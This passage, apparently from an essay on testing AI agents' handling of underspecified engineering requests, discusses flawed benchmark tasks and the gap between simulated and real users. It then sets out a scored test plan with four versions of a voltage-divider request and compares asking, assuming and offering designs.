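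AI agents picked out the suspect tasks and engineers confirmed them. Between 4% and 10% of the tasks in each benchmark were flawed. In one version of VerilogEval, 14 of the 21 tasks that every model failed had a flaw. The true proportion could be higher, because Wang and colleagues examined only tasks that models consistently failed. They would have missed a flawed task if a model guessed the intended meaning. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's score by up to 3.8 percentage points and hardly changed Claude 3.7's.

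In a test of underspecification, the missing reset is deliberate, so the tester has to decide in advance which readings are acceptable. One person's list isn't enough, since even the two people who built AgenticTO disagreed on eight of 41 contested results. It would be safer for several engineers who didn't build the tool to write down their readings independently, and for the tester to accept any reading that fits the text and that at least one of them can defend.

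### Do simulated users behave like people?

Most of these tests rely on simulated users, who tend to be easier to work with than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users do the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People often wrote very short messages and left details out, while the simulated users supplied names, addresses and order numbers at once. In a divider test, such a simulated user might mention the battery before the tool asked, and the tool would get credit for handling a gap it hadn't detected.

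Tests with simulated users can understate or overstate how often an agent succeeds with real people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that on tasks where an agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of this difference may be chance, because they had sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. They also found that changing only the model that played the user could move the agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points.

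Results from customer service may not carry over to engineering, and the evidence from coding is more mixed. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared real and simulated users of coding agents and picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, which is close to chance. But a simulated user can sound real and still be a poor test. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with new agents. In 96.1% of replays, the *SWE-Together* simulator at some point passively accepted the agent's work or just told it to continue. A simulator that had only a list of the user's goals erred the other way, asking for something before the real user had in 77.5% of replays.

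Checking the simulator is difficult as well. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as revealing every requirement at the start or approving broken work. Four existing methods for judging simulators detected at most six of the ten. The agent's success rate isn't a good check either. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated user had broken its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs.

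A tester can limit the problem by giving the simulated user only what a real one would know, which for the divider excludes the resistor values, and by having it sometimes reply "I don't know". Including difficult users is also worthwhile, since replacing a cooperative user with a vague one cut Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward from 0.57 to 0.43 in experiments by Ta and colleagues. People should also complete a smaller set of the same tasks, as Zhou and colleagues recommend for customer service, to see whether the tools still rank in the same order.

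### A test plan for the divider

The plan uses four versions of the request. All of them state the voltages, the data rate and the supply tolerance, and say that the sensor and microcontroller switch on and off together, so the tool has no reason to ask about that hazard. They differ in what they say about power:

1. The device runs from the mains.
2. The request doesn't mention power, but the circuit is for a factory control panel. One hidden user in 20 has a battery.
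3. The request gives no clue about power. Three hidden users in ten have a battery, and all of them know whether they do.
4. The device runs on a battery, and the request says to "keep the current reasonable". Three hidden users in ten would prefer the high-resistance divider and the rest the low-resistance one. None of them can give a figure for current or battery life, but each can choose between two designs.

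A design that fails when the supply drifts by 10% scores 0. Any other design scores 10 minus the loss from the earlier table, and the users in version 4 count as the battery and mains users in that table. The tester also deducts 1 for a question, 1.5 for a pair of designs and 0.1 for a note that states an assumption. Half of the users who get the wrong design notice the note and correct the assumption, so their total loss is 2 instead of the full amount. These deductions are illustrative. The table shows the average score over all the hidden users.

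| Version | Right response | Ask | Assume openly | Assume silently | Offer a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mains power stated | Build it | 9.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 2. Probably mains | Assume mains and say so | 9.0 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 3. No clue, user knows | Ask | 9.0 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| 4. User can't say, but can choose | Offer low and high resistance | 6.7 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 8.5 |

In version 3, for example, a tool that assumes openly does best with the low-resistance divider. The 30% of users with a battery lose 2 if they notice the note and 10 if they don't, or 6 on average. The expected loss is therefore 1.8, plus 0.1 for the note. A tool that assumes silently still does best with the middle divider.

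A tool that always gave the right response would total 37.1. One that always assumed openly would total 35.7, one that always assumed silently 34.9, one that always offered a pair 34.0, and one that always asked 33.7. Because these totals are close, the tester should report each version separately.

The same test should include both the impossible request and its feasible version, and count correct refusals and false alarms separately. Each version also needs several wordings, preferably written by different people, in case a tool has learned the usual phrasing. When Wang and colleagues reworded circuit descriptions without changing their meaning, the score of CodeV, a model trained specifically for such circuits, fell by 9.6%.

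The least certain number in the plan is the share of users who correct a wrong assumption when a note states it. In version 2, stating the assumption beats staying silent only if more than a quarter of the battery users correct it. In version 3, stating it would also beat asking a question if more than seven in eight of them corrected it. A tester could measure this share by giving real engineers a finished divider with the wrong assumption written beside it and counting how many correct it.
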